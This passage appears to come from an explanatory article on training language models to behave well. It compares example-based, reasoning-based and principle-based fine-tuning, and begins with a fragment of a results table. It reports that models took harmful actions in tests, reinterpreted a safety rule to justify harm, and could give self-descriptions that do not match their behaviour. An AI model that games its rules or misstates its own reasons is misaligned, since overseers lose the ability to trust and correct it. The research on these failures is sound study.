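| Qwen2.5-32B | 68 | 48 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 14 | 7 |

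The SFT examples were simple conversations, so the improvement carried over to a very different setting. On Qwen3-32B, however, SFT with reasoning caught up when given enough examples, and both methods brought misconduct close to zero. The documents may therefore mostly reduce the number of examples needed, at least on a test this easy.

Explaining the rules also seems to make them harder to misuse. After training on bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the original rules reduced it to 2%.

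Examples can also include the reasons for good behaviour. When Kutasov and colleagues used responses that discussed the ethics of the situation, misconduct fell to about 3%, compared with 15% when the responses only showed good behaviour. More examples of this kind reduced it to about 1%. A set one twenty-eighth the size, in which users faced the dilemmas and the assistant advised them, worked equally well. It is better evidence that the model learned a general lesson, because its examples are so different from the test.

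The way the advice was written also suggests a partial answer to the problem of the demonstrator. Claude drafted each response, then rewrote it using the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting step, misconduct rose to 19%. So a model given good principles can write better examples than its first drafts, though people still have to choose the principles and check the results.

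*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) goes further by varying the principles. Each training prompt comes with a random selection of written principles, so the model has to learn to reason from whichever ones it receives. The researchers test the model on principles absent from training. Training this way makes the desired behaviour easier to change later, but it relies even more on the quality of the principles.

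None of these methods shows directly why a model behaves as it does, because the reasons it gives are also text it has learned to produce. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. They also acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful actions in other situations. *Self-CTRL* (2026) addresses part of this problem by using RL to make a model's stated principles match its behaviour, and reports a closer match on kinds of request outside the training data. But a model can also achieve this match by changing what it says about itself while behaving as before.
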